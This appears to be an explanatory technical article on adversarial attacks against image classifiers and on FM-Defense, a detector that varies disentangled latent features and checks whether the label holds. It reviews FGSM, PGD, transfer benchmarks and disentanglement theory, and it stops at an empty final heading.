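# Defending image classifiers by manipulating semantic features, and whether such defences withstand transfer attacks

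## Adversarial images, features and the two meanings of transfer

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gives a wrong answer, while a person sees no relevant difference. For images, the change is usually faint noise spread over all the pixels. Battista Biggio's group and Christian Szegedy's group demonstrated the effect on neural networks in 2013, and researchers have proposed defences since. Some defences work on an image's features, such as the thickness of a pen stroke or the expression on a face, instead of its pixels. The defender varies the features to see whether the classifier's label changes, rebuilds the image from them, or cleans them inside the classifier.

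Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) proposed a defence of this kind, FM-Defense, in *Defending Adversarial Attacks via Semantic Feature Manipulation*. A normal handwritten 7 should still be classified as a 7 when its strokes get a little thicker. They argue that an adversarial 7 should lose its false label under the same change, because the perturbation "lacks transferability". Most of the field uses "transferability" to mean something else, and the difference matters when judging whether such a defence works.

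### A small change within a budget

Let $x$ be an image, $y$ its true label, $f$ the classifier and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for

$$x^{adv} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_p \le \epsilon} L(f(x'), y),$$

which is the image, among all those within distance $\epsilon$ of the original, on which the classifier does worst. The attack succeeds if $f(x^{adv}) \neq y$. This is the formulation in Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a large benchmark of attacks by a different group from the one behind FM-Defense. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label, and not just any, mounts a targeted attack.

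The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Under the most common measure of distance, the $L_\infty$ norm, no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. This limit is a rough substitute for requiring that a person see no relevant difference. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls this way of constraining the attacker "highly limited" but defends it, arguing that a system that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too.

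*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example. VGG-19, a standard image classifier, recognises a photograph of a robin with 98.23% confidence, but misclassifies it after a change of at most 4/255 per pixel. An ordinary digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so under this limit a value of 120 can become any whole number from 116 to 124.

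It is easiest to see why such small changes are enough in a classifier that only multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that if an attacker moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an $\epsilon$ of 4/255 shifts the sum by about 2,360 times the average weight, although no single pixel visibly changes. Random noise of the same size has no such effect because its changes cancel out on average. Real networks are not linear, but the paper argues that they are close enough to linear for the same attack to work.

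Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) carries the trick over to a whole network. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which each pixel would have to move to make the answer worse, and moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this with a smaller step and, after each step, pulls the image back inside the budget. I-FGSM, where the I stands for "iterative", is a close variant that starts from the unaltered image. In the 2026 benchmark, I-FGSM takes ten steps of 1.6/255 with a budget of 16/255. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very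 similar losses. They conjecture that no attack that relies only on gradients will do much better than PGD.

Defences that manipulate semantic features are usually compared with two that don't use them, adversarial training and randomised smoothing. In adversarial training, the defender attacks the classifier during training and teaches it the correct labels of the attacked images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy against their strongest attack with full access to the classifier, and more than 64% against attacks computed on another model. In randomised smoothing, the defender adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most frequent answer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved that this answer cannot change within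 a certain radius of the image. They certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet photographs for changes of Euclidean length below 0.5. For comparison, changing every value of a 224-by-224 image by 4/255 produces a change of length about 6.

### What counts as a feature

In the everyday sense, a feature is an attribute that a person can name, such as how thick the strokes of a 7 are, how far it leans, or whether a face is smiling. FM-Defense depends on attributes that can vary without changing which digit or person the image shows.

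A program can vary such an attribute in a given image by using an autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short description, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that description. Each entry in the description is a latent code. If training has gone well, changing one code changes only one attribute. In the version of FM-Defense for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, one code (number 13) controls thickness, another controls slant, and a third controls how far the digit stretches.

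For face photographs of 128 by 128 pixels, each latent code is a 64 by 64 grid of numbers called a feature map, and there are 256 of these maps. The defender shifts every number in one map by the same amount. The link to nameable attributes is loose here. Wang and colleagues report that some maps correspond to recognisable attributes, but for detection on faces they used a single randomly chosen map.

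The classifier also has features of its own. Each of its layers multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by a matrix, adds an offset and sets negative results to zero. The outputs of the middle layers are called intermediate activations. No one has assigned them a meaning, but the label depends on them, and an attacker who changes pixels can change the label only by changing these activations.

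Latent codes lie outside that path. The encoder is a separate network trained to rebuild images rather than label them, so a perturbation that severely disrupts the classifier's activations may barely change the latent codes. Altering latent codes is therefore quite different from denoising activations, although both can be described as working "on features". Similarly, feature-level attacks disrupt a model's intermediate activations rather than semantic features such as stroke thickness.

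### What the attacker knows

Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers, complain that researchers have seldom formalised what an attacker knows, which makes results hard to compare. Part of the problem is that an attacker's knowledge of the classifier is separate from their knowledge of the defence.

An oblivious attacker does not know that a defence is in place, but may know everything about the classifier. In the FM-Defense experiments, the attacker has full access to the classifier but does not know about the detector, which flags suspicious images, or the purifier, which tries to repair them. Wang and colleagues call this a "black-box setting". Elsewhere the phrase usually means that the attacker cannot look inside the classifier, so comparing the FM-Defense results with other black-box results means comparing attackers who know different things.

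A transfer-only attacker computes a perturbation on a surrogate model and hopes that it also fools the victim model, the classifier under attack. The attacker cannot inspect the victim and does not query it while preparing the attack. Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude from their survey that such attacks may be less difficult than people had thought. A transfer-only attacker may or may not know about the defence. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) describe an attacker who knows what kind of detector the defender uses and how the defender trained it. This attacker trains a copy of the detector on other data and attacks the copy.

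An adaptive attacker knows the defence and optimises against it. Carlini and Wagner re-implemented a detector that gives the classifier an extra class for adversarial images. On MNIST, it flagged 98.5% of attacks made without knowledge of the detector. Their adaptive attack on the defended classifier succeeded every time, with perturbations only about 10% larger.

Carlini and colleagues conclude from such experience that the defender should assume, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows the method, and may keep secret only something easy to replace, like a key. They call stopping an attacker who is unaware of the defence "an absolute bare-minimum". They argue that robustness to an attacker with full knowledge implies robustness to one with less, but not the reverse. Success against transfer attacks alone would therefore be weak evidence of robustness to an adaptive attacker.

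### One word for two claims

Write $\delta$ for a perturbation that fools classifier $f$ on image $x$, $g$ for a change of features (encode the image, alter one latent code, decode), and $h$ for some other classifier. "The perturbation transfers" can mean either of these:

- survival under feature change: $f(g(x+\delta)) \neq y$. The classifier stays the same and the image changes.
- transfer between models: $h(x+\delta) \neq y$. The image stays the same and the classifier changes.

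FM-Defense relies on adversarial perturbations failing to survive changes to an image's features. Wang and colleagues reason that a perturbation is unstructured and made for a single image, so its effect on that image's morphs (the versions the decoder rebuilds after a change to one latent code) will be erratic. Their detector counts how many morphs keep the label the classifier gave the input, so a perturbation escapes detection only if it produces the same wrong label on nearly all of them.

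A transfer-only attacker relies on transfer between models, which simple attacks achieve poorly. In the 2026 benchmark, I-FGSM images fool the surrogate they were made on, ResNet-50, 99.6% of the time, but their success rates on seven other ordinary classifiers range from 7.5% to 36.5%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the perturbation fits the peculiarities of one network too closely.

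Whether a perturbation transfers to other classifiers does not show whether it survives feature manipulation, or the reverse. A perturbation may exploit patterns that many classifiers respond to, and so fool them all, yet vanish when a decoder redraws a 784-pixel digit from some 20 numbers, which are too few to encode arbitrary noise. An error may also come from the weights of one particular classifier and be so strong there that no change of thickness undoes it, while a classifier with other weights is unaffected. A low transfer rate is therefore no evidence for the premise of FM-Defense, and a high one does not refute it.

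Attackers can, however, optimise for survival. The method in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) is expectation over transformation: instead of maximising the loss on one image, the attacker maximises the average loss over many randomly changed versions of it,

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{g}\left[L(f(g(x+\delta)), y)\right].$$

The experiment made adversarial images from 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a randomly chosen target label, and tested every image under 1,000 random transformations. On average, the images remained adversarial 96.4% of the time. This is strong evidence that adversarial perturbations are not inherently fragile. It doesn't settle whether they would survive FM-Defense, which varies internal attributes instead of making external changes such as rotation and shifting.

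Whether an adversarial perturbation survives also depends on which image changes the attacker designed it to withstand. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) studies networks that label every pixel of a scene. Perturbations designed to withstand JPEG compression or blurring did poorly when the defender converted the image to greyscale or jittered its colours, whereas those designed for greyscale carried over best to the other changes.

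The same averaging helps with transfer between models. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Arbitrary Style Transfer* (Ge, 2023) computes the perturbation over copies of the image that a second network has restyled, changing colours and textures but keeping the content recognisable. This Style Transfer Method (STM) mixes the restyled copies with the original to keep their meaning consistent for the classifier. The 2026 benchmark includes it alongside attacks that warp the image (DeCoWA) or combine random transformations with random noise (OPS). All three build on MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to I-FGSM, so that each step retains part of the previous ones. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, counting every wrong answer, including those on images that the victim would have got wrong without the attack.

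| Attack | Basis for the perturbation | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | the image itself | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 |
| MI-FGSM | the image itself, with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 |
| STM | restyled copies | 97.5 | 90.2 | 56.7 |
| DeCoWA | warped copies | 92.6 | 98.7 | 59.8 |
| OPS | randomly transformed copies with noise | 99.8 | 98.8 | 90.6 |

VGG-16 is an older convolutional network in the same family as the one in the robin example, and ViT is a vision transformer, with a very different architecture from the surrogate. These figures measure transfer between models, so they do not show that an STM image would keep its false label after a change of stroke thickness. But they weaken the reason for expecting it to lose that label, which was that the attacker makes the perturbation for a single image. STM makes the perturbation for a whole family of images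 that share their content and differ in style. Wang and colleagues tested FM-Defense only against FGSM, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, none of which averages over altered copies. They concede that its good results may be due to the attacks being too weak.

A defender has to start with the features, because the rest of the defence depends on being able to change one attribute without disturbing the others. The next steps are to detect adversarial images and repair the flagged ones. The defender can also clean the classifier's activations, with or without running a detector first. The defender then tests the defence, first against transfer attacks by someone unaware of it and then against an attacker who has studied it.

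## Learning image features that can be changed one at a time

In FM-Defense, a change in a morph's label is informative only if the morph is still a plausible picture of the same class. The defender therefore needs a decoder that produces plausible images from altered codes, and at least a few codes that control a harmless feature, such as stroke thickness, without also changing the digit. The training images have no labels for stroke thickness, so the networks have to learn such codes from the images alone.

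### From the autoencoder to the beta-VAE

A plain autoencoder encodes an image $x$ as codes $z$, decodes them into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and is trained only to minimise the squared difference $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$. That is enough for compression, but the decoder is trained only on the codes of training images, so codes in between may decode to blurred images. If the classifier then changes its label, the cause may be the blur rather than an attack.

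The variational autoencoder (VAE) fills these gaps by adding noise. For each code, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the decoder receives a random draw from the normal distribution they define. It therefore learns to rebuild the image from a whole neighbourhood of codes. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)),$$

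where $q(z|x)$ is the distribution of codes that the encoder assigns to image $x$. The prior $p(z)$ is a standard normal distribution, in which every code has mean 0 and variance 1 and all codes are independent. The first term is high when the decoder rebuilds the image well. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they match. For a single code it equals $\frac{1}{2}(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2)$. A code with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 costs about 3.8, while a code that ignores the image, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, costs nothing. Training therefore keeps codes vague and close to zero unless precision improves the reconstruction.

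The beta-VAE multiplies the second term by a number $\beta$, usually larger than 1. Because the codes are independent in the prior, a stronger pull towards it tends to give each attribute its own code, a property known as disentanglement. It also makes the reconstructions worse. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, explain the cost by splitting the KL term, averaged over the data set, into two parts:

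$$\mathbb{E}_{x}[\mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))] = I(x;z) + \mathrm{KL}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)).$$

Here $q(z)$ is the distribution of codes across all images. Penalising the last term encourages independence, but the penalty weight $\beta$ applies equally to $I(x;z)$, the amount of information the codes carry about the image.

### A penalty on dependence alone

Kim and Mnih's remedy is to leave $\beta$ at 1 and add a separate penalty for dependence between codes. Wang and colleagues adopt it for FM-Defense, in a model they call the combo-VAE, which also has class-specific codes for repairing images. For each image, training maximises

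$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)) - \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big).$$

The last divergence, the total correlation, compares the joint distribution of the codes with the one they would have if each kept its own distribution but was independent of the others. Wang and colleagues set its weight $\gamma$ to 40.

Calculating total correlation directly would require a pass through the whole data set at every training step, so Kim and Mnih estimate it with a third network, a discriminator. They encode a batch of 64 images, which gives 64 real code vectors. They then encode a second batch and shuffle each code separately across the images, so that the thickness value from one image ends up with the slant value from another. Shuffling preserves the distribution of each code but removes any connection between codes. The discriminator learns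 to output the probability $D(z)$ that a vector is real rather than shuffled, and the average of $\log\frac{D(z)}{1-D(z)}$ over real vectors approximates the total correlation. The encoder learns to lower this estimate while the discriminator continues to train. In FM-Defense, all three terms of the objective update the encoder, but only the reconstruction term updates the decoder.

Suppose there are two codes, thickness and slant, each with a standard normal distribution. *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) gives an exact formula for the total correlation of normally distributed codes. If these two codes have correlation $\rho$, the formula reduces to $-\frac{1}{2}\ln(1-\rho^2)$. The table compares a correlation of 0.8, where thick digits nearly always lean to the right, with no correlation.

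| | Correlation 0.8 | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal discriminator's output for a thick digit leaning right (1.5, 1.5) | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Ideal discriminator's output for a thick digit leaning left (1.5, −1.5) | 0.0002 | 0.50 |
| Total correlation | 0.51 | 0 |
| Penalty at $\gamma = 40$ | 20.4 | 0 |

In the correlated case, digits with thickness 1.5 have a mean slant of about 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.6. A defender who holds thickness fixed and changes the slant to −1.5 moves it 4.5 standard deviations from that mean. The decoder was almost never trained on this combination, so its output may be unrecognisable, which would make a clean image look suspicious. When the codes are independent, the same change produces an ordinary digit.

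Kim and Mnih found that the discriminator consistently underestimated the true total correlation, although the true value did fall during training, and fell further with a higher $\gamma$. Their best average result on an artificial set of simple two-dimensional shapes came at $\gamma = 40$, the value that FM-Defense uses for digits and clothes. It scored about 0.82 on their measure of disentanglement, against 0.73 for the best beta-VAE, with the same reconstruction error of about 45. So the penalty makes features more independent with less loss of reconstruction accuracy, at least on images of that kind. Some loss remains, and a defender who raises $\gamma$ still has to check that clean images keep their labels after being encoded and reconstructed.

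### Choosing the codes and their ranges

Wang and colleagues trained the combo-VAE on 20,000 clean images per data set. They used 20 codes for MNIST and 10 for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Their published network ends in 2 × 10 encoder outputs, enough for a mean and a variance for each of ten codes, so it does not match the twenty codes used for MNIST.

Too few codes leave out detail that the classifier may need. If there are too many, some can collapse to the prior and carry no information about the image. Changing such a code doesn't alter the picture, so the classifier gives every morph the same label whether the image is adversarial or clean, which makes the code useless for detection.

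A person then has to decide which codes are safe to vary, usually by changing one code in steps, decoding each step and looking at what changes. A code is safe if it alters only attributes that don't determine the class. Examples are the thickness code for digits and the three codes that control style in Wang and colleagues' pictures of trousers. However, a code that is safe for one class can be unsafe for another, since one that only restyles trousers might lengthen a T-shirt until it becomes a dress. Kim and Mnih consider this inspection too subjective and time-consuming for comparing methods, but they point out that it is the only option when nobody knows the true attributes, as with face photographs.

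Wang and colleagues also found that some codes are much better than others at exposing the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST, and suggested choosing codes by experiment. But a defender would need adversarial examples for those experiments, which weakens their claim that FM-Defense needs none.

Each chosen code also needs a normal range, the interval within which the defender may move it. Wang and colleagues set these ranges empirically on clean validation images, again relying on a person to judge the results. If training has brought a code close to a standard normal distribution, its value lies between −2 and 2 for about 95% of clean images, so that interval is a natural starting point. Because an altered set of codes can still decode to an unnatural image, Wang and colleagues draw random changes from a gradually widening interval until they have enough values within the code's normal range.

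This check is applied to each code separately. In the correlated example above, 1.5 is an ordinary thickness and −1.5 an ordinary slant, so both pass, although the combination almost never occurs. Separate ranges are therefore safe only to the extent that the codes are independent. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) measured total correlation in both the noisy draws that the penalty acts on and the encoder's mean outputs, which researchers usually treat as the representation. With stronger regularisation, total correlation generally fell in the noisy draws but rose in the mean outputs. A defender who starts from the mean codes may therefore be working with more correlation than the training objective suggests.

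### Independent codes can still mix attributes

Low total correlation is necessary for disentanglement but not sufficient, as Kim and Mnih stress. Total correlation would be zero if every code ignored the image. The reconstruction term prevents this, but codes can be informative and independent while each still mixes several image features.

The penalty can even cause mixing. Suppose thickness and slant are correlated at 0.8 in the training images because of how people write. Two codes that each track one of these features faithfully then incur the penalty of 20.4. If one code instead tracks their sum and the other their difference, the codes are independent and the penalty disappears, but changing either code changes both thickness and slant.

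Uncorrelated attributes are no safer, according to a theorem by Locatello and colleagues. Let $z$ have at least two components and a density that factorises, $p(z)=\prod_i p(z_i)$. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, while almost everywhere

$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j,$$

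so that changing any one component of $z$ changes every component of $f(z)$.

The proof builds such a function. First it stretches each component separately until it has a standard normal distribution. Then it rotates the whole cloud of points, using a rotation or reflection that involves every component, and finally undoes the stretching. A standard normal cloud is perfectly round, so rotating it leaves the distribution unchanged. With two codes, turning the axes by 45 degrees gives

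$$z_1' = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

If $z_1$ is thickness and $z_2$ is slant, each new code after this rotation controls a blend of the two. A decoder that first undoes the rotation produces exactly the same images with the same frequencies, so no method can determine from images alone which pair of codes is the true one, even with more images.

How much this hurts FM-Defense depends on which attributes a code mixes. A code that mixes thickness with slant is still usable, since neither attribute changes the digit. A code that mixes thickness with the shape of the top stroke may turn a 7 into a 9, and then the classifier would be right to change its answer. So the defence needs only a few codes that can vary without changing the image's class, even if each code mixes several attributes. The defender can test for this with clean images, which have class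 labels. The person who picks the codes therefore supplies some supervision, while the theorem covers training without any. But the theorem still means that such training isn't guaranteed to produce usable codes.

It also applies to arbitrary data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) acknowledges that real images may have structure that steers training towards the right solution, but Locatello and colleagues found that luck played a large part in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods with six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds on seven data sets, all simpler than photographs. The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest came down to the seed, the arbitrary number that fixes the random starting point. They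 also found no way to recognise a good run without labels for the attributes. Settings chosen for their success on one data set did at least as well on another as a randomly picked model in only 59.3% of trials. In FM-Defense, then, code 13 is known to control thickness in only one trained network. After retraining, someone has to check again for a code that controls thickness, and there may not be one.

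### Stable features on photographs

In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) propose a theoretical alternative to assuming statistical independence, because separate concepts, such as hair length and gender, can be correlated. They require that concepts affect the image in perpendicular directions. If $g$ is the function that turns concepts into an image, then $\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_i}\cdot\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}=0$ for any two different concepts $z_i$ and $z_j$.

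In the rotation example, suppose a unit of thickness changes the image by a vector of length 3 and a unit of slant changes it by a perpendicular vector of length 1. The effects of the two blended codes then have a dot product of $(3^2-1^2)/2 = 4$, so they are not perpendicular and the blend can be detected. If both vectors had the same length, the dot product would be zero and the blend would go undetected. Simon and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the true concepts can be recovered even when they are correlated, provided that every combination of values is possible. The order of the concepts and the scale of each remain arbitrary, and a scale may be stretched unevenly. Their proof for independent concepts allows at most one to be normally distributed, whereas FM-Defense pushes every code towards a normal distribution.

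Galperin and Köthe (2026), in *From Core to Detail*, apply the same idea to CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs that FM-Defense also uses. They train normalizing flows, invertible networks with as many codes as there are pixel values, and penalise effects that are not perpendicular. Since nobody knows the true attributes of a face, they test whether the same features reappear when training starts from a different seed. Up to 150 features did, compared with at most 16 for tuned variants of the beta-VAE and none for ordinary flows. Some of the recurring features correspond to head pose or the direction of gaze, though Galperin and Köthe call these interpretations tentative.

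This is the most encouraging result for a defender who wants to work with photographs, because it directly addresses the dependence on luck. But the largest images had 12,288 values, equivalent to 64 by 64 pixels in colour, and showed only faces. An invertible network also reproduces its input exactly, including any perturbation, so a defender would have to discard the less important features before decoding. Galperin and Köthe show that this works on random noise, which is easier to remove than an adversarial perturbation.

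Progress elsewhere is uneven. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025), a benchmark for sequences such as video, found some synthetic sets close to solved, but no method scored above 0.85 on either version of dSprites, a set of simple moving shapes. *Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025) reports good results on real images with a model trained under weak supervision on an annotated synthetic set and then transferred to unannotated microscope images. The researchers chose microscopy partly because the number of attributes is limited. That is hardly true of ImageNet, whose classes range from birds to vehicles and share no attribute like stroke thickness.

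The earlier defence in *Featurized Bidirectional GAN* (Bao, Liang and Wang, 2018) needed many more codes for harder images. It describes digits with a ten-way category code and four continuous codes, and clothes with eight continuous codes, but photographs of house numbers needed four category codes and 128 continuous ones. The continuous codes that the paper illustrates control blur, brightness, background colour and a feature at the edge of the picture. A defender could vary the first three without changing the digit, but they are close to the ordinary image transformations that FM-Defense was supposed to improve on.

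### The face experiment

For faces, Wang and colleagues dropped the total-correlation penalty, and shifting one randomly chosen feature map still exposed approximately 100% of the attacks. They present this as an advantage because it simplifies the defence, but it also casts doubt on their explanation of why the defence works. Without the penalty, training did less to make the maps independent, and the shifted map wasn't chosen for its meaning. The experiment is evidence that adversarial faces are sensitive to some kind of change, but it can't show that the change has to be semantic or interpretable.

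The encoding doesn't compress the image either, since its 256 maps contain 1,048,576 numbers, about 21 times as many as the 49,152 values in a 128-by-128-pixel colour photograph. It therefore lacks the bottleneck that keeps arbitrary noise out of a reconstructed digit, although the KL term may still limit how precisely the maps record the image.

A simpler explanation would be that these attacks leave the image only just inside the wrong class, so almost any disturbance removes the false label. A defender could check this by repeating the face test with random pixel noise that changes the image by the same amount as the shifted map. If the noise exposed the attacks equally well without changing the labels of clean faces, the learned features would add nothing to detection.

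## Detecting an attack by varying features and watching the label

The FM-Defense detector makes many altered versions of an image, changing one feature at a time, and counts how often the classifier's label stays the same. It needs a trained encoder $E$ and decoder $D$, a set of latent codes that a person has judged safe to vary, and the classifier $f$ that it protects. For an input $x$, Wang and colleagues proceed as follows:

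1. Classify $x$ and record the label $f(x)$, which may be false.
2. Encode $x$ into its codes $z = E(x)$.
3. Change one code $n$ times within its normal range, leaving the others as they are.
4. Decode each altered set of codes into a morph and classify the morph.
5. Calculate the resistance for that code, which is the share of morphs that keep the label $f(x)$.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every selected code, and flag the image if any resistance is below that code's threshold.

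If $\Delta_j$ is the $j$-th change to code $i$, and there are $m$ codes, the resistance is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(D(z_1,\dots,z_i+\Delta_j,\dots,z_m)) = f(x)\big],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the two labels agree and 0 if they don't. The experiments use $n = 100$. Suppose a clean 7 keeps its label on 96 of 100 thickness morphs, while an attacked 7 that the classifier takes for a 3 remains a 3 on only 22. With a threshold of 30%, the thickness code alone is enough to flag the attacked image. The clean image still has to pass the same test for every other code.

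The detector compares each morph with the input rather than with a plain reconstruction of it. On MNIST the decoder redraws the digit from 20 numbers and may lose the perturbation. Every morph of the attacked 7 would then be classified as a 7 again, and the resistance of the false label would be zero even if the thickness had never changed. A defender can separate the effect of reconstruction from that of manipulating features by decoding the unaltered codes and checking whether the false label remains. Wang and colleagues don't report this comparison, so it is unclear how much each effect contributes to their success on digits.

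### Natural morphs and clean-only thresholds

Wang and colleagues use a stochastic search to choose changes that keep the morphs natural. The search starts with a narrow interval of possible changes, draws $B$ of them at random and keeps those that leave the code within its normal range. It then widens the interval by $\Delta r$ and draws again, repeating until it has kept 100 changes.

Suppose a thickness code has a normal range of −2 to 2 and an image has a value of 1.5. The search keeps a change of 0.3, which gives 1.8, but rejects a change of 0.9, which gives 2.4. It also keeps a change of −0.9, which gives 0.6. Most morphs of an image near the edge of the range therefore fall on one side of its original value.

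The choice of $B$ and $\Delta r$ affects how strictly the morphs test the label's stability. If $B$ is 100 and $\Delta r$ is tiny, the first round may supply all 100 morphs, each so close to the reconstructed input that they barely test the label. If the steps are large, the morphs spread over the whole range and the label changes for more clean images. Wang and colleagues list neither value among their settings, so anyone repeating the experiment has to find them by trial.

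The defender uses 2,000 clean validation images to set each code's threshold low enough that at least a share $\rho$ of them pass. With $\rho$ at 99.9%, a code may flag at most 2 of the 2,000, so the defender can sort the resistances and put the threshold at the third lowest. This requires no adversarial examples, an advantage over detectors that learn from known attacks. But it also makes each threshold depend on two odd-looking digits. A count of 2 in 2,000 is statistically compatible with a true flagging rate of up to about 0.36%.

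The alternative is to use the same threshold for every code. Wang and colleagues use this approach for most of the detection figures they report on MNIST.

### The trade-off on digits

For each data set, Wang and colleagues tested the detector on 5,000 clean images and the 5,000 attacked images made from them. They used three attacks. FGSM had a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77/255. That is nearly five times the 16/255 used in the transfer benchmark. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the classifier with a linear one and steps towards the nearest boundary until the label changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier. In every case, the attacker was oblivious to the detector.

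According to the paper's abstract, the method detects "nearly 100%" of adversarial examples, but on MNIST this involves a trade-off. The first three columns of the table give the reported results for uniform thresholds. The last three apply those results to a stream of 10,000 images, of which 100 (1%) are attacks.

| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Clean images passed | Attacks flagged among 100 | Clean images flagged among 9,900 | Share of flagged images that are attacks |
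|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | over 75% | 81% | about 75 | 1,881 | 3.8% |
| 30% | 85–93% | 75% | 85–93 | 2,475 | 3.3–3.6% |
| 85% | 99.9% | 13% | about 100 | 8,613 | 1.1% |

Wang and colleagues suggest 30% as a balanced threshold because overall accuracy peaks there, at nearly 80%, on a test set in which half the images are attacks. In the stream of 10,000, where 1% of images are attacks, the same threshold flags about 2,560 images, and only about one in 29 of them is an attack. At 85% the detector flags some 8,700 images, of which 1.1% are attacks, barely more than in the stream as a whole.

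Wang and colleagues accept this many false alarms because they expect the purifier to restore the correct labels of wrongly flagged images. With a threshold of 85%, though, the detector hardly sorts the images. It sends nearly nine in ten to the purifier, so the purifier's accuracy on clean images largely determines how well the whole defence works. The reported figures are also not quite consistent. The detector is said to flag about 80% of clean images at thresholds of both 60% and 100%, but a threshold of 100% must flag at least as many as one of 85%.

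In theory, per-code thresholds produce far fewer false alarms than uniform thresholds, for which the reported rates are 19%, 25% and 87%. If each of 20 codes flags at most 0.1% of clean images, together they flag at most 20 × 0.1% = 2%, reached only if no two codes flag the same image. A 2% rate would mean 198 false alarms in the stream above. Even if the true rate were 0.36% for every code, the total could not exceed 7.2%.

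A uniform threshold ignores the 0.1% limit, so this isn't a contradiction, but it shows how low the per-code thresholds would have to be. At a uniform threshold of 5%, the 20 codes together flag 19% of clean digits, so at least one code must flag 0.95% or more, over nine times the limit. To stay within the limit, the defender would have to set that code's threshold below 5%, so it would flag an image only if more than 95 of its 100 morphs lost the label.

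Wang and colleagues say that per-code thresholds generally did better than uniform ones. They also write that false alarms increase as $\rho$ rises, but they define $\rho$ as the share of clean images that should pass, so false alarms should fall. The results for uniform thresholds are therefore safer to rely on, and a reader shouldn't treat the near-perfect detection rate and the 0.1% limit as describing one working detector.

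Some of the attacked images may not have fooled the classifier. Without any defence, the MNIST classifier still classified 21.2% of the FGSM images correctly. If these stayed in the test set, about 1,060 of the 5,000 images had no false label to detect. Flagging them would count as a success, but would not show that false labels change easily when features are varied.

The method also takes a lot of computation. Twenty codes with 100 morphs each require 2,000 decodings and 2,000 classifications per image, or 20 million of each for the stream of 10,000. A defender can stop at the first code that falls below its threshold, but must test all 20 before accepting an image. Using fewer morphs makes the resistance estimate less precise. If the true value is 30%, 100 random morphs give a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, and 25 give about 9.2.

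### Complete separation on faces

The detector did much better on CelebA. Clean faces kept their label on up to 100% of morphs, while attacked faces all kept theirs on fewer than 80%. With a threshold of 90%, the detector caught every attack and flagged no clean image. If that holds for all 5,000 clean faces in the test, the true false-alarm rate is probably below about 0.06%. This would mean at most six false alarms alongside 100 detected attacks in the stream of 10,000, which is good enough to be useful.

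One reason may be that the face detector varies only a single feature map, so a clean face must pass one test instead of 20. It also needs only 100 morphs. The size of the change probably matters too, because Wang and colleagues say that clean faces are stable "within a certain value range", and a small enough change won't alter any clean face's label.

### Clean images that lose their label

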